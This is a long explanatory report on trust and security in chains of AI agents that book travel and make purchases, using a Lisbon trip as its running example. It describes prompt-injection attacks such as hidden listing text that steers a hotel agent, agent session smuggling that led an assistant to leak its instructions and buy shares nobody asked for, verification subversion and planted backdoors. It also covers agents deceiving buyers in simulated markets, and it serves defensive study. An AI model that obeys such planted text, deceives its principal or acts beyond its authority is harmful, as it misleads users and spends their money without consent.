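# Chains of AI agents that book and buy for a user: how far each intermediary can be trusted and checked

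## What happens when an AI agent hands a booking to other agents

People who buy a holiday from a travel agent usually depend on several businesses but deal only with the travel agent. The travel agent buys the hotel stay from a wholesaler, which contracts for rooms in bulk and resells them. The wholesaler leaves the arrangements at the destination to a local operator, which places the guest in a particular hotel. If the room overlooks a building site, any of the four businesses may be at fault, and the client has probably never heard of the wholesaler or the local operator.

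AI agents can now take some of these positions. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions, such as searching, messaging or paying. When a person asks one agent to book a trip, that agent can pass parts of the job to other agents, which can pass parts on again. This sequence, in which a task and some authority move from the user to one agent and then to the next, is a delegation chain. Each handover is a hop, and any agent between the user and the final seller is an intermediary. The user, the first agent, the merchant and the bank each see only a small part of the chain, yet they all depend on the intermediaries.

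### A trip to Lisbon

Suppose a user gives an assistant, A, a budget of $3,000 for five nights in Lisbon. The user wants a quiet hotel room at a refundable rate. A hires a travel agent, B, run by another company. B hires three specialists: C for the hotel, D for the flights and E for the car between the airport and the hotel. A keeps $400 for meals and unexpected costs and divides the rest as follows.

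| Hop | Task | Information | Authority | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to A | Arrange the trip | Dates, wishes, passport and contact details | Choose suppliers and buy | Up to $3,000 |
| A to B | Book hotel, flights and car | Dates, wishes, passport and contact details | Buy these three things only | Up to $2,600 |
| B to C | Book five hotel nights | Name, dates, "quiet, refundable" | Reserve one room | Up to $1,400 |
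| B to D | Book the flights | Name, dates, passport details | Buy one return ticket | Up to $1,100 |
| B to E | Book the car | Phone number, flight number, hotel address | Reserve two rides | Up to $100 |

Authority here means permission to commit the user to something, such as a price or a cancellation rule. C may have authority to commit the user to $1,400 without holding any money, if the hotel charges the user's card directly. Conversely, an agent that holds the card number can spend money without authority to do so. Nothing in the arrangement so far stops B from sending C information that its task doesn't require, such as a passport number when C is reserving a room.

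Agents report back up the chain. E cannot order the car until D has supplied a flight number and C has supplied an address. The user reads a summary that A wrote from B's summary, which B wrote from three others. If C books a non-refundable room and reports it as refundable, B and A will repeat the mistake.

The vocabulary of delegation comes from law and economics. A principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts, in this case the user. An agent, in the older and wider sense, is whoever acts on the principal's behalf, human or machine. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that delegation assigns responsibility and authority as well as dividing up a job, so that somebody becomes accountable for the outcome. B sub-delegates when it hands the hotel booking to C along with part of the authority it received from A.

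Some tasks are better suited to being handed on than others. Tomašev and colleagues list several relevant properties, including how easy the result is to check, whether it can be undone, and how far success is a matter of taste. D's work is easy to check because a ticket shows its date, route and fare, though a cheap fare may be impossible to cancel. C's work is harder to judge because nobody can confirm that a room is quiet until someone has slept in it, and people disagree about what quiet means.

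Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, which arises when a principal delegates to an agent whose motives differ from its own. The agent may then put its own aims first or withhold information. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed or recognised that they were being evaluated. They expect this to change once agents act for many people and firms that don't know one another's objectives. The Lisbon chain already fits that description. C's model may have no aims of its own, but the company that runs C may earn a commission from one hotel group and have configured C to prefer it. The result for the user would be the same as if C were disloyal.

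Chains can also fail without any conflict of interest. Organisation theorists call the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question the zone of indifference. Tomašev and colleagues argue that this zone is wide in current AI systems because a model complies with any request that does not trigger its safety filters or conflict with its system instructions. A small misunderstanding early in a long chain can then pass through every later agent, each acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". Suppose A shortens "quiet and refundable" to "quiet" when it writes to B, B passes this on to C, and C books the cheapest quiet room, with no refund. Each agent after A did what the previous one asked. The researchers recommend deliberate friction, meaning that an agent should stop and query a request that is permissible but ambiguous. That seems right for a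 $1,400 hotel bill, but people delegate errands largely to avoid such questions.

The law dealt with agents handing work to other agents long before software did. The Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* forbids a delegate to delegate further. This is usually justified on the grounds that the principal chose a particular person and relied on their judgement. Commerce could hardly function under the strict rule, so the law made exceptions. Under Section 190 of the Indian Contract Act of 1872, for example, agents may not hand on work that they expressly or impliedly undertook to do in person, unless the custom of the trade allows a sub-agent or the nature of the job requires one. Catholic canon law is stricter further down the chain, where a person who holds a sub-delegated power may not pass it on again without an express grant.

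A human travel agent benefits from the exception for custom, because agencies ordinarily book through wholesalers and clients can be presumed to know this. AI agents have no comparable trade custom yet, so it is much less clear that a user who types "book me a trip to Lisbon" has agreed to B, let alone to C, D and E. A cautious design would ask the user at the start whether A may hire other agents, and how many hops down the chain may go. If it does not ask, the law of subagents has rules on who pays.

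### Four questions inside "can I trust it?"

A user deciding whether to trust C needs to know who the agent is, what it is allowed to do, whether it is competent, and whose interest it serves. Each question requires different evidence, and people often mistake a good answer to one for a good answer to the rest.

Checking agent C's identity means confirming which company runs C and that the software answering belongs to that company. A digital credential can establish this. C's permission depends on what the user granted and what agents A and B passed down. A signed mandate, which records what the user allows an agent to buy or pay, can help prove that permission. Neither the credential nor the mandate shows how well C chooses hotels.

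An agent's competence has to be judged by its performance, because an agent that orders the wrong laptop may still have flawless credentials and full permission. Rzeczpospolita's *Cztery kursy Ubera i znikomy ruch na Airbnb* reports that in a simulation run by the payment company Visa, 22 shopping agents had to buy a television, a laptop and a hair-styling device, and did so correctly only 57 percent of the time. Booking a hotel with a cancellation rule and a noise requirement is no simpler than these ordinary purchases. B cannot settle the matter by asking C how sure it is. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, which makes it hard to match the trust placed in an agent to its real ability.

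Loyalty is the hardest of the four to check from outside. C could prove its identity, stay within $1,400 and have information on every hotel in Lisbon, yet still send each guest to the hotel that pays C's operator the most. The booking would look proper. Detecting the bias would require knowing which other rooms were available that day and why C passed them over, and C is the one that has that information.

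Merchants have similar questions. In The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*, Tony Bates, who heads the customer-service software company Genesys, says that brands need to know whom an agent represents, what it has authority to do and what it intends. He does not list competence, perhaps because a badly chosen hotel is at first a problem for the traveller rather than the hotel.

### Where the travel-agent comparison fails

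Many human intermediaries need a licence to trade. They also have a reputation, an office and a bank account, and a dissatisfied client can complain, post a review or sue. Part of this carries over to AI agents, because a company normally stands behind an agent and can hold the licence and the assets. The comparison with human intermediaries therefore fits the operator of C better than C itself.

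An operator can run a thousand copies of C at once, so a fault in C reaches a thousand travellers on the same afternoon, whereas a thousand human clerks would make different mistakes. Because software is easy to copy, an operator can also close an agent that has collected bad reviews and open the same software under a new name. This costs far less than it would cost a travel agency to move premises and hire staff.

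The company that runs C can just as easily replace the underlying model in seconds without changing C's name or address. C's good record from last month was then earned by the old model, and B may have no way to detect the change.

The third difference has no close human counterpart and comes from how language models work. A model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which is which. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in material that an agent reads, and the agent treats it as instructions. For example, while comparing hotels for the Lisbon trip, C might open a listing where the owner has written, in white letters on a white background, that booking systems must choose this hotel and report every other one as full. C may obey this instruction, which a human clerk would not see and would dismiss if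 they did.

An attacker can do this without breaking into C, stealing a password or changing C's code. C's credentials and any certificate it earned in testing remain valid. Con artists fool human clerks too, but a clerk can usually tell the boss's instructions from the text of a brochure. The chain makes the problem worse because C's reply to B is also text, and if the planted sentence survives into that reply, B reads it too.

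AI agents do have some advantages as intermediaries. They can keep a complete log of their messages, which few travel agencies do for their phone calls. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that for routine tasks, AI agents may also be easier to monitor than people and require less negotiation over terms. For tasks with serious consequences, they suggest a human could be the better choice, because the expense of rigorous checks may make an AI agent cost more.

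Their paper also lists four options for an AI agent with a job to do. It can do the work itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, use an outside agent it already trusts, or hire one it has never worked with. A human agency has good reason to avoid strangers, because finding and vetting them takes time, but an AI agent could contact a new one for every booking.

Two open protocols handle much of the communication. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, such as a hotel's reservation system. Agent2Agent (A2A) carries messages between agents, including agents from different vendors, as McConnon explains in *AI shops, so you don't drop*. Anthropic has driven the development of MCP and Google that of A2A, according to *AI Protocols* (2025), a draft circulated at the IETF, the internet's main standards body. C would use MCP to look up free rooms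 and A2A to tell B what it had found. Either protocol can safely deliver a message that contains bad advice.

### What consumer agents can buy at the end of 2026

OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, take on continuing errands, such as watching for a lower price or preparing a refund request, and have been available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide since 2 December 2026, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Far fewer people can let a dot pay, because the payment service OpenAI announced on 13 November in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) began with US subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan.

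ChatGPT Wallet requires the user to approve every purchase, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026). The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as Face ID. The card network then issues a token, a stand-in with its own number, security code and expiry date, so that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, setting limits on spending, categories or periods instead of approving each purchase. It has reason to go slowly, because its earlier service, Instant Checkout, made frequent errors and put merchants off with its fee, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI retired that service in March 2026.

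Google has begun offering hotel booking to users in the United States inside AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Search Engine Journal's *Google Starts Rolling Out Hotel Booking In AI Mode* lists ten partners, including Booking.com, Expedia, Hilton and Marriott. The user picks the room, reads the cancellation policy and pays through Google Pay, while the hotel or booking site remains the seller. Users still have to go to an airline or another site to book flights.

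The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* reports a real purchase in which an AI agent from the company Booked AI searched for a flight, booked it, paid and obtained the ticket after the customer had approved the fare. Mastercard, the travel-technology firm Travelport, the payment-data firm Basis Theory and the airline also took part, but they supplied ordinary booking and payment systems, so the chain included several companies but only one AI agent.

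Other sellers have blocked outside agents. United Airlines is blocking unauthorised ones from booking its flights, according to PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own*, a month after JPMorgan Chase barred such agents from customer accounts. Amazon has blocked Meta's personal agent, Muse. Walmart announced in October that it would allow agents with restrictions, according to *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. Each agent would have its own profile on the customer's account, with approval of every purchase as the default and optional spending limits of, for example, $50, $100 or $200, all too low to cover the hotel in Lisbon.

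Few people book or order through AI agents yet. Uber's finance chief told analysts that outside agents booked four rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million rides and deliveries altogether. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that DoorDash has had perhaps several hundred agent orders in total, and that agents account for a negligible share of Airbnb's nearly half a million bookings a day. PYMNTS found that traffic from language models makes up less than 1 percent of room nights at Booking Holdings, the owner of Booking.com.

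Distrust explains part of this. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a survey by the identity-management company Okta in which 31 percent of consumers said they would be likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it, and 67 percent said they would be unlikely to. But convenience probably matters as much. Uber's chief executive pointed out that ordering a ride takes a median of 50 seconds, so an agent can save little time. Airbnb's Brian Chesky gave almost the opposite reason for travel, saying that most people enjoy the research and do not want to hand it over. The numbers are also early, since Muse and dots launched only in September.

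Nobody appears to have published a count of agent purchases that pass through several independent agents, but the products on sale suggest there are very few. Typically one provider's agent deals directly with a merchant's website or booking system, and any sub-agents tend to belong to the same provider. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave each user one dot at launch and plans to let people run several. A team of dots would be a delegation chain, but OpenAI would build, run and update every agent in it and, unlike any company in the Lisbon chain, could inspect the whole chain if something went wrong.

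The components for longer chains of agents are nevertheless appearing. An A2A agent card is a public file in which an operator describes an agent and how to reach it. *Booking.com Announces Its MCP Server In An A2A Card* (Lane, 2026) draws on 934 cards that conform to the standard. Booking.com's card advertises an MCP server, which connects agents to tools, so an outside agent that follows the card may still reach a database rather than another agent. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT* that, since November, eligible American online businesses have also been able to create agents inside ChatGPT that answer customers' questions.

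Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are preparing a more general arrangement, the Personal Agent Protocol, with partners that include Walmart, Shopify and Stripe. According to The Paypers, a business would choose whether a customer's agent reaches it through its ordinary web pages, a programming interface, or an agent of its own for matters that need conversation, such as a warranty claim. The partners have not yet published a specification, and they might add payment later. If the plan succeeds, the first outside agent that many assistants deal with will work for the seller.

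## How a compromised intermediary can act against the user

An AI agent is compromised when its behaviour serves someone other than its principal. The reason may be an attack, the way its operator built it, or an incentive that the principal doesn't know about. For example, a hotel-booking agent is compromised if it hides its commission and chooses hotels based on it. Disclosing the commission makes this an ordinary business arrangement, because clients can then allow for the bias. An agent that makes an honest mistake is not compromised.

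### Hijacked, dishonest, paid or mistaken

Agent C, the hotel specialist in the Lisbon chain, could fail the user in any of these ways.

| C is | What happens in Lisbon | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked by text it read | A listing contains hidden instructions and C books that hotel | The planted text, if C kept a copy of the page |
| Built to cheat | C confirms a room that it never reserved and keeps the deposit | The hotel has no reservation, but a copied passport number leaves no sign |
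| Paid to steer | C books an adequate hotel that pays its operator and leaves out better ones | Nothing in the booking, only the operator's contracts and the rooms C passed over |
| Merely wrong | C overlooks the word "non-refundable" | The terms of the rate, for anyone who reads them |

A user who ends up in a noisy room at $280 a night can't tell from the room whether C followed instructions that the hotel owner planted in the listing, favoured a paying partner or misread a map. B needs to identify the cause before it hires C again, but evidence of a hijacking may not last, because the owner can remove the instructions as soon as the booking arrives.

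A dishonest operator has good reason to let C behave well at first. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) covers this kind of fraud against coding agents, in which a website gives real help and then exploits the trust it has earned. Twenty correct bookings are weak evidence that the next one will be correct if the operator is waiting for an expensive trip.

Wu and colleagues found that most leading models recommend a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when the operator's instructions merely hint at a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) followed up with ten open-source models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the figure fell to 1.0 percent. B could ask C for such a table with almost no effort, but this helps only if C's operator has not also told C which hotels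 to leave out.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) kept the traveller and the trip the same and changed only the travel agent's message. A simulated traveller accepted the offer 7.69 percentage points more often when the agent's commission shaped the message than when the message gave only facts. The models were small and fairly old, and Liu picked borderline cases in which a message could change the decision, so the effect across all bookings is probably smaller. But Liu also cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 human participants, in which sponsored e-books made up 61.2 percent of selections through an AI shopping interface, against 22.4 percent through ordinary search. Most participants did not notice the steering.

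Even without an attacker, an agent's mistakes can cost the user just as much. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same 3,600 booking tasks, built from 179 real hotels in New York. The average price per night ranged from $247 to $393 depending on the model, a difference of $730 over five nights, which is more than half of C's budget. Some of the weaker models kept choosing the hotel at a certain position in the list, which anyone who controls the order can exploit. Agents also miss old shopping tricks, such as prices that change during the purchase. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.1 consistently failed to notice these changes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 90 percent of such tasks under one of the two prompts.

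### The confused deputy

Computer security called a hijacked agent of this kind a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The company gave the compiler permission to write in a system directory because it recorded statistics about its own use in a file there. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

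One customer gave the compiler the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to write there, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found them all inadequate. The compiler could refuse that one file name, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could refuse the whole directory, but some customers might legitimately need to write there. Each new rule created a security hole in one program or broke another. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program that has valid permissions and is tricked into using them by someone who lacks them.

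C is in the same position when it reads a hotel listing. B has authorized it to commit the user to $1,400, and the hotel owner has no such authority. If a sentence planted in the listing makes C book the owner's hotel, the owner has used B's authority without forging or stealing anything. Tomašev and colleagues apply Hardy's term, "confused deputy", to agents that outsiders or hostile content trick into misusing their genuine credentials.

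The compiler was easier to repair than C because it received the file name as a separate input and the engineers could add a command for choosing which of its two authorities to use. Hardy preferred a deeper change, in which the customer supplies the permission together with the file name. C receives B's request and the hotel owner's sentence through the same input, so it can only guess whose authority each one carries.

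### How hostile text gains standing on its way up

In a chain, the deputy passes its mistake to other agents as information. Suppose a hotel's listing falsely states that the neighbouring hotels are closed for building work. C reads this in the hotel's own advertisement, where some suspicion would be natural. B reads it in a reply from C, the specialist it hired, and A reads it in B's summary. Each agent has more reason to believe the claim than the previous agent had, although the claim is still false.

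*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) formally defines this problem. The warrant of a claim P is a pair ⟨O, I⟩, where O is the observations behind the claim and I is the rules of inference that lead from them to P. Only a new observation or a new valid inference can strengthen the warrant. An architecture launders a claim when the claim's warrant is weak before it passes through a tool or agent and strong afterward, although neither O nor I has grown. In the Lisbon case, O is still one sentence from an interested party, however many agents repeat it.

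Instructions can gain authority in the same way as facts. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) tested this on coding agents, which compress long histories into summaries that serve as their memory. The experimenters planted a ban on editing a certain file, then gave the summary to a fresh agent whose task required editing that file. The agent avoided the file in 98 percent of runs when the ban had come from the user, 92 percent when it had come from a tool's output, and 6 percent when there was no ban. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this provenance loss, meaning that a later component reads the same words but can no longer tell outside data from authorised policy.

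Trusting some sources less than others does not solve this. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a memory system that gives little weight to claims from the open web. A false claim planted there directly never changed the system's answer, but the same claim always did when it arrived through a tool the system trusted. Labelling the claim with its original source stopped this completely, but the system's caution also made it ignore true corrections from sources it rated poorly. A hotel's own notice that its lift is broken would be one such correction.

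A language-model agent may act on instructions hidden in the data it receives from another agent, such as a sentence placed in a "hotel name" field. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that traditional distributed systems rarely interpret arbitrary text from a peer as new policy. A booking database, for example, would store the sentence as the hotel's name. The attacker doesn't need access to the channel between the agents. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), a compromised sub-agent with few privileges can pass instructions upward in its normal replies.

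Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how often this works. They built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, in which an orchestrator handed out tasks and collected the results, and tried 14 routes of attack with 50 texts each. Text planted in tool output made an agent act outside its role in 43 percent of attempts. Text in messages between agents succeeded in 31 percent. These are the highest rates among the three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, all of which are now old.

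Even at these rates, taking over every agent in a long chain is not easy. If the two steps were independent, planted text would take over C and then B in about 13 percent of attempts, and it would have to succeed once more to take over A. But the attacker rarely needs to control the whole chain, because B can book the wrong hotel without being compromised if it accepts false information from C.

Paul and Nandy cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31 to 2.8 percent by having agents sign each message and record where its content came from. In the Lisbon case, the signature would help less than one might expect from these figures, because a hijacked C still holds its own key and would sign the poisoned reply. B would learn only that the reply came from C. The record of origin could help more, since it might show B that a claim about the neighbouring hotels began in a competitor's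 listing.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how easily agents deceive one another. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model carried out a harmful request when a peer agent made it. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found more resistance. Attempts to extract a secret in a group conversation among agents mostly failed, and the one time an agent revealed it, the other two did not repeat it. In a second set-up, where one agent coordinated several others over the A2A protocol, a single attempt failed in all five trials, but repeating the same text up to 15 times succeeded in three of five. A sub-agent in a long conversation routinely gets that many chances.

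### What a malicious sub-agent can do

Tomašev and colleagues list six threats from a malicious delegatee, meaning an agent or human that accepts a task intending to cause harm. The simplest is data theft. C could keep and sell the name and travel dates it needs for the reservation, along with any passport number that B sent unnecessarily. C could also return subtly corrupted results, such as a report that overstates a competing hotel's price by $60. B would then compare the hotels correctly but with a false price.

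If B uses a language model to check C's work, C can hide text in its reply that might persuade the checking model that the hotel meets every requirement. Tomašev and colleagues call this verification subversion. The checking model is therefore one more model that hostile text can influence.

C could exhaust resources by placing and cancelling hundreds of reservations, or by asking B endless questions while B pays for every answer its model writes. It could use malware to gain access that nobody granted it, perhaps to B's other customers. It could also plant a backdoor by doing the job properly but hiding something in the result for later use. For example, C could book an excellent hotel in Lisbon but add a line to the booking details file that makes B favour C's partners on the next trip. Corrupted results do some immediate damage that someone may notice, but a backdoor is harder to find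 because the booking itself is good.

The same harms can occur without the intent that the definition requires. A hijacked C can leak the same passport number even if its operator is honest, and the operator may be as surprised as the user. Harm can also begin before B hires anyone. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes an attack through a specialist's public agent card. If the hiring agent's model reads the card without a strict boundary between description and instruction, hostile text in the card can make the agent send user data to the attacker.

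### A hidden share purchase

In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack that a malicious sub-agent can carry out through conversation alone. Its researchers built a financial assistant that worked for the user and a malicious research assistant that the financial assistant consulted remotely through A2A. The attack, which they named agent session smuggling, works because an A2A session can continue for many turns and both agents remember the earlier ones.

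In one demonstration, the user asked for news about the AI market, and the financial assistant passed the request to a research assistant. Before answering, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions. In replying to them, the financial assistant disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation, which included a request for the investment portfolio.

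In the other case, the research assistant sent extra "processing requirements" before delivering the news summary. The financial assistant followed them and bought ten shares the user hadn't asked for. Its activity log recorded four extra actions between the request and the reply, but an ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news.

The same approach would suit C. It could ask B whether the traveller has a medical reason for wanting a quiet room, how much money is left for the hotel, and what the flights cost. A human hotel clerk might ask the same questions, and a helpful B would probably answer them, letting C work out the most it could charge.

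These proofs of concept show that the attack is possible but give little evidence of how often it would work. The share purchase also assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, though the first demonstration showed one way to find out. Palo Alto Networks, which sells products against such attacks, had not seen the method used in practice. It found no flaw in A2A itself. The attack exploited the financial assistant's trust in its partner, and other protocols that keep a session's history would have the same problem.

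### Valid signatures on a manipulated choice

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates to try to prevent unauthorised purchases. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) tested whether an attacker could manipulate a purchase without tampering with the signatures.

The researchers built a shop with four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One served the shopper, one presented the merchant's goods, one processed payments and one held the users' payment and address details. They ran ten trials in each condition, always with the task of finding basketball shoes for outdoor use.

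In the first attack, a dishonest merchant hid instructions in a product description. That product ranked first in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it. In six of the attacked trials, the ranking plainly contradicted the shopper's request, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so it is harder to say how much the hidden text contributed.

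In the second attack, a dishonest user tried to persuade the system to release someone else's details. The system exposed another user's data in two of ten trials, and in three more it began to look for the data but did not release it. In a typical failure, it accepted the attacker's claim to be another person and did not check it again. A compromised intermediary could make the same claim on behalf of a traveller it has never dealt with.

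All the mandates stayed valid because the signatures protected the purchase after approval, and the attack on the ranking took place while the shopping agent was still choosing. Debi and colleagues therefore distinguish execution integrity from decision integrity. A purchase has decision integrity if the agent chose it in the user's interest, and a signature on the finished order cannot establish that.

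These results need some caution because ten trials give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. An attack that works 75 percent of the time would succeed in all ten trials about once in every eighteen sets of ten, and two leaks in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also several generations old. The planted shoes were ranked first, but in the version of AP2 tested, the shopper still had to approve the basket and could have rejected them. People who delegate their shopping because they don't want to compare shoes may be less likely to do that.

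### Markets run by agents

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which assistants acting for customers ordered meals or hired building contractors from agents acting for businesses. Some businesses used invented credentials, false reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the business that used prompt injection.

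In the same experiments, every model strongly preferred the first offer it received, even without manipulation. The models chose the first offer in 60 to 100 percent of cases and almost never chose the third. Sonnet 4.5, the model that was hardest to deceive, chose the first offer every time in some conditions, so it did not compare prices in those cases and a business could win its custom by answering quickly. If B behaved like this, C could get the Lisbon booking just by replying before the other hotel specialists.

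*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied dishonest sellers in a simulated second-hand market of 100 agents. After 30 days, a different model took over 20 of the agents, and the simulation ran for another week. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully, but all five models still tried to promise one item to several buyers. Sales targets and deadlines raised the number of such attempts from 71 to 107, although nobody had told the agents to break the rules. A hotel agent under pressure to fill its quota could similarly sell one room to two travellers, even if its operator had no dishonest intent.

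The researchers also instructed agents to exploit other traders. The share of these sellers' committed deals that went through with a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15.4 to 33.4 percent. Results varied widely by model, with the share reaching 55.5 percent for GPT-5.4 but rising only from 13.1 to 16.2 percent for GPT-5.5. The platform still recorded 83 percent of all deals as completed, compared with 86 percent under ordinary instructions, so the exploitation was barely visible in its records.

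Cheating raised average weekly earnings on paper from $20 to $33 per agent. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the figures, assuming that buyers who inspected the goods would find the faults and refuse the sale. Nearly all of the advantage disappeared, leaving $17.65 for sellers with ordinary instructions and $18.18 for cheats. Inspection before payment works well for a second-hand camera but is less useful to someone booking a Lisbon hotel from another country.

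### Do better models resist more?

AI agents generally resist malicious instructions planted in the text they read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model gave way to some attacks, and the success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. The model's family and training mattered more than its capability, so an intermediary can't assume that an agent that is good at finding hotels is also hard to hijack. By the autumn of 2026, some recent models from Google and Anthropic gave way to fewer than 1 percent of the attacks that people had written for such contests. But *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) suggests that these models may remain vulnerable to automated attackers that adapt to their target.

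An attack success rate below 1 percent in a contest is less reassuring for a market than for one conversation, because most contest attempts are failures that a real attacker would discard. A hotel owner can test texts privately until one works, then put it in the listing, where every copy of C will read it.

More capable buyer agents are also of limited help when the sellers' descriptions are false. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up markets where ten real data tools competed for customers. A seller agent wrote each tool's description and was instructed only to get its tool chosen more often. The buyers were strong agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but they could judge the tools only by their descriptions.

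The sellers' claims became more exaggerated under all five seller models. With four of them, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers kept choosing tools that worked. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers listed functions their tools didn't have and copied one another's descriptions until they were nearly alike. On the Amazon data tools, buyers' success at choosing a tool that could answer their question fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent, close to the 28 percent they would have achieved by choosing at random. They often took the first tool on the list.

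In a shorter rerun, the exaggeration became mild again after one sentence was added asking sellers to claim only what their tools return. But the operator of the selling agent decides whether to include that sentence, and B has no say. Tang and colleagues suggest that the marketplace should publish its own records of what each tool delivers. A hotel marketplace could likewise publish records of C's cancellations, complaints and refunds that C doesn't write itself.

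## How authority can be narrowed at each handover

Each agent in a chain can limit the damage a hijacked agent could do by passing on only the authority that the next job needs. A hijacked hotel agent, for example, can spend only what its permissions allow, but it can still lie to the agent that hired it, however few permissions it has.

### Authority, identity and intention

Authority that software can enforce is whatever a resource will let the holder do. The resource might be an airline's reservation system or a folder of passport scans. For most of the Lisbon trip, it is the payment service that holds the user's card, called the wallet here. If the wallet pays any hotel bill up to $1,200 when agent C asks, C has that authority, even if the user has never heard of C.

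Agents usually show their authority with a token, a piece of data the service can check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this check, called authorisation, from authentication, which only establishes who is making the request.

An agent can also stay within its authority and still book something the user doesn't want. C has the authority to book a non-refundable room above a nightclub for $1,150, although the user asked for a quiet room at a refundable rate.

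Authority can spread without anyone deciding to grant it. O'Reilly describes a finance assistant that has access to a customer database and asks another agent to summarise recent transactions. The other agent then works on customer records that no policy allowed it to see. B would create the same problem by forwarding its own wallet token to C, because the wallet would treat C's requests as B's.

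### The subset rule

Attenuation is the rule that an agent may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. Write P for the set of requests that a resource would accept from an agent, such as "pay this hotel $900 at a refundable rate". The rule then requires

P(C) ⊆ P(B) ⊆ P(A)

Each new restriction removes some of the requests the wallet will accept, so the wallet would also accept from B any request it accepts from C, and from A any request it accepts from B.

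Suppose the user pays for meals separately, so A can pass the whole $3,000 to B. B then caps C at $1,200 for the hotel, D at $1,400 for the flights and E at $400 for the car transfers. If a planted sentence in a hotel listing hijacks C, the wallet will still block C from buying a flight or paying a $1,300 hotel bill.

The rule gives no such protection against problems higher in the chain. A hijacked B has the full $3,000 and could hand all of it to an accomplice, because the rule lets an agent pass on everything it holds. O'Reilly recommends a stricter rule, under which a sub-agent always receives fewer permissions than its parent.

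O'Reilly also describes a chain in which a payer asks a bookkeeping agent for a payment and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to make it. Only the banking agent needs the power to move money. Similarly, B could be allowed to pass hotel money to a hotel agent but not to spend it. The subset rule alone does not separate these two rights. Tomašev and colleagues suggest separating them with "meta-permissions", which would govern what an agent may grant to others.

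The rule can be hard to check when several companies are involved. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions across hops. If B's token permits "lodging" and C's permits "short-stay accommodation", a program cannot tell whether C's permission falls within B's.

### OAuth and the names of earlier agents

OAuth is the standard behind the buttons that let one app use a person's account with another company. The user approves the request, an authorisation server issues an access token, and the app presents the token to the service. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading a calendar. This works well for a single handover, but an agent in a chain cannot narrow its access token itself and has to request a new one from the authorisation server.

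The standard for doing so, called token exchange, dates from 2020 and has the number RFC 8693. C presents the token it received, together with proof of its own identity, and the server issues a new token, which may have narrower scopes. The new token can name the user as its subject ("sub") and C as the current actor ("act"). Earlier actors appear inside C's entry, each nested in the one that followed it:

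```
{ "sub": "user",
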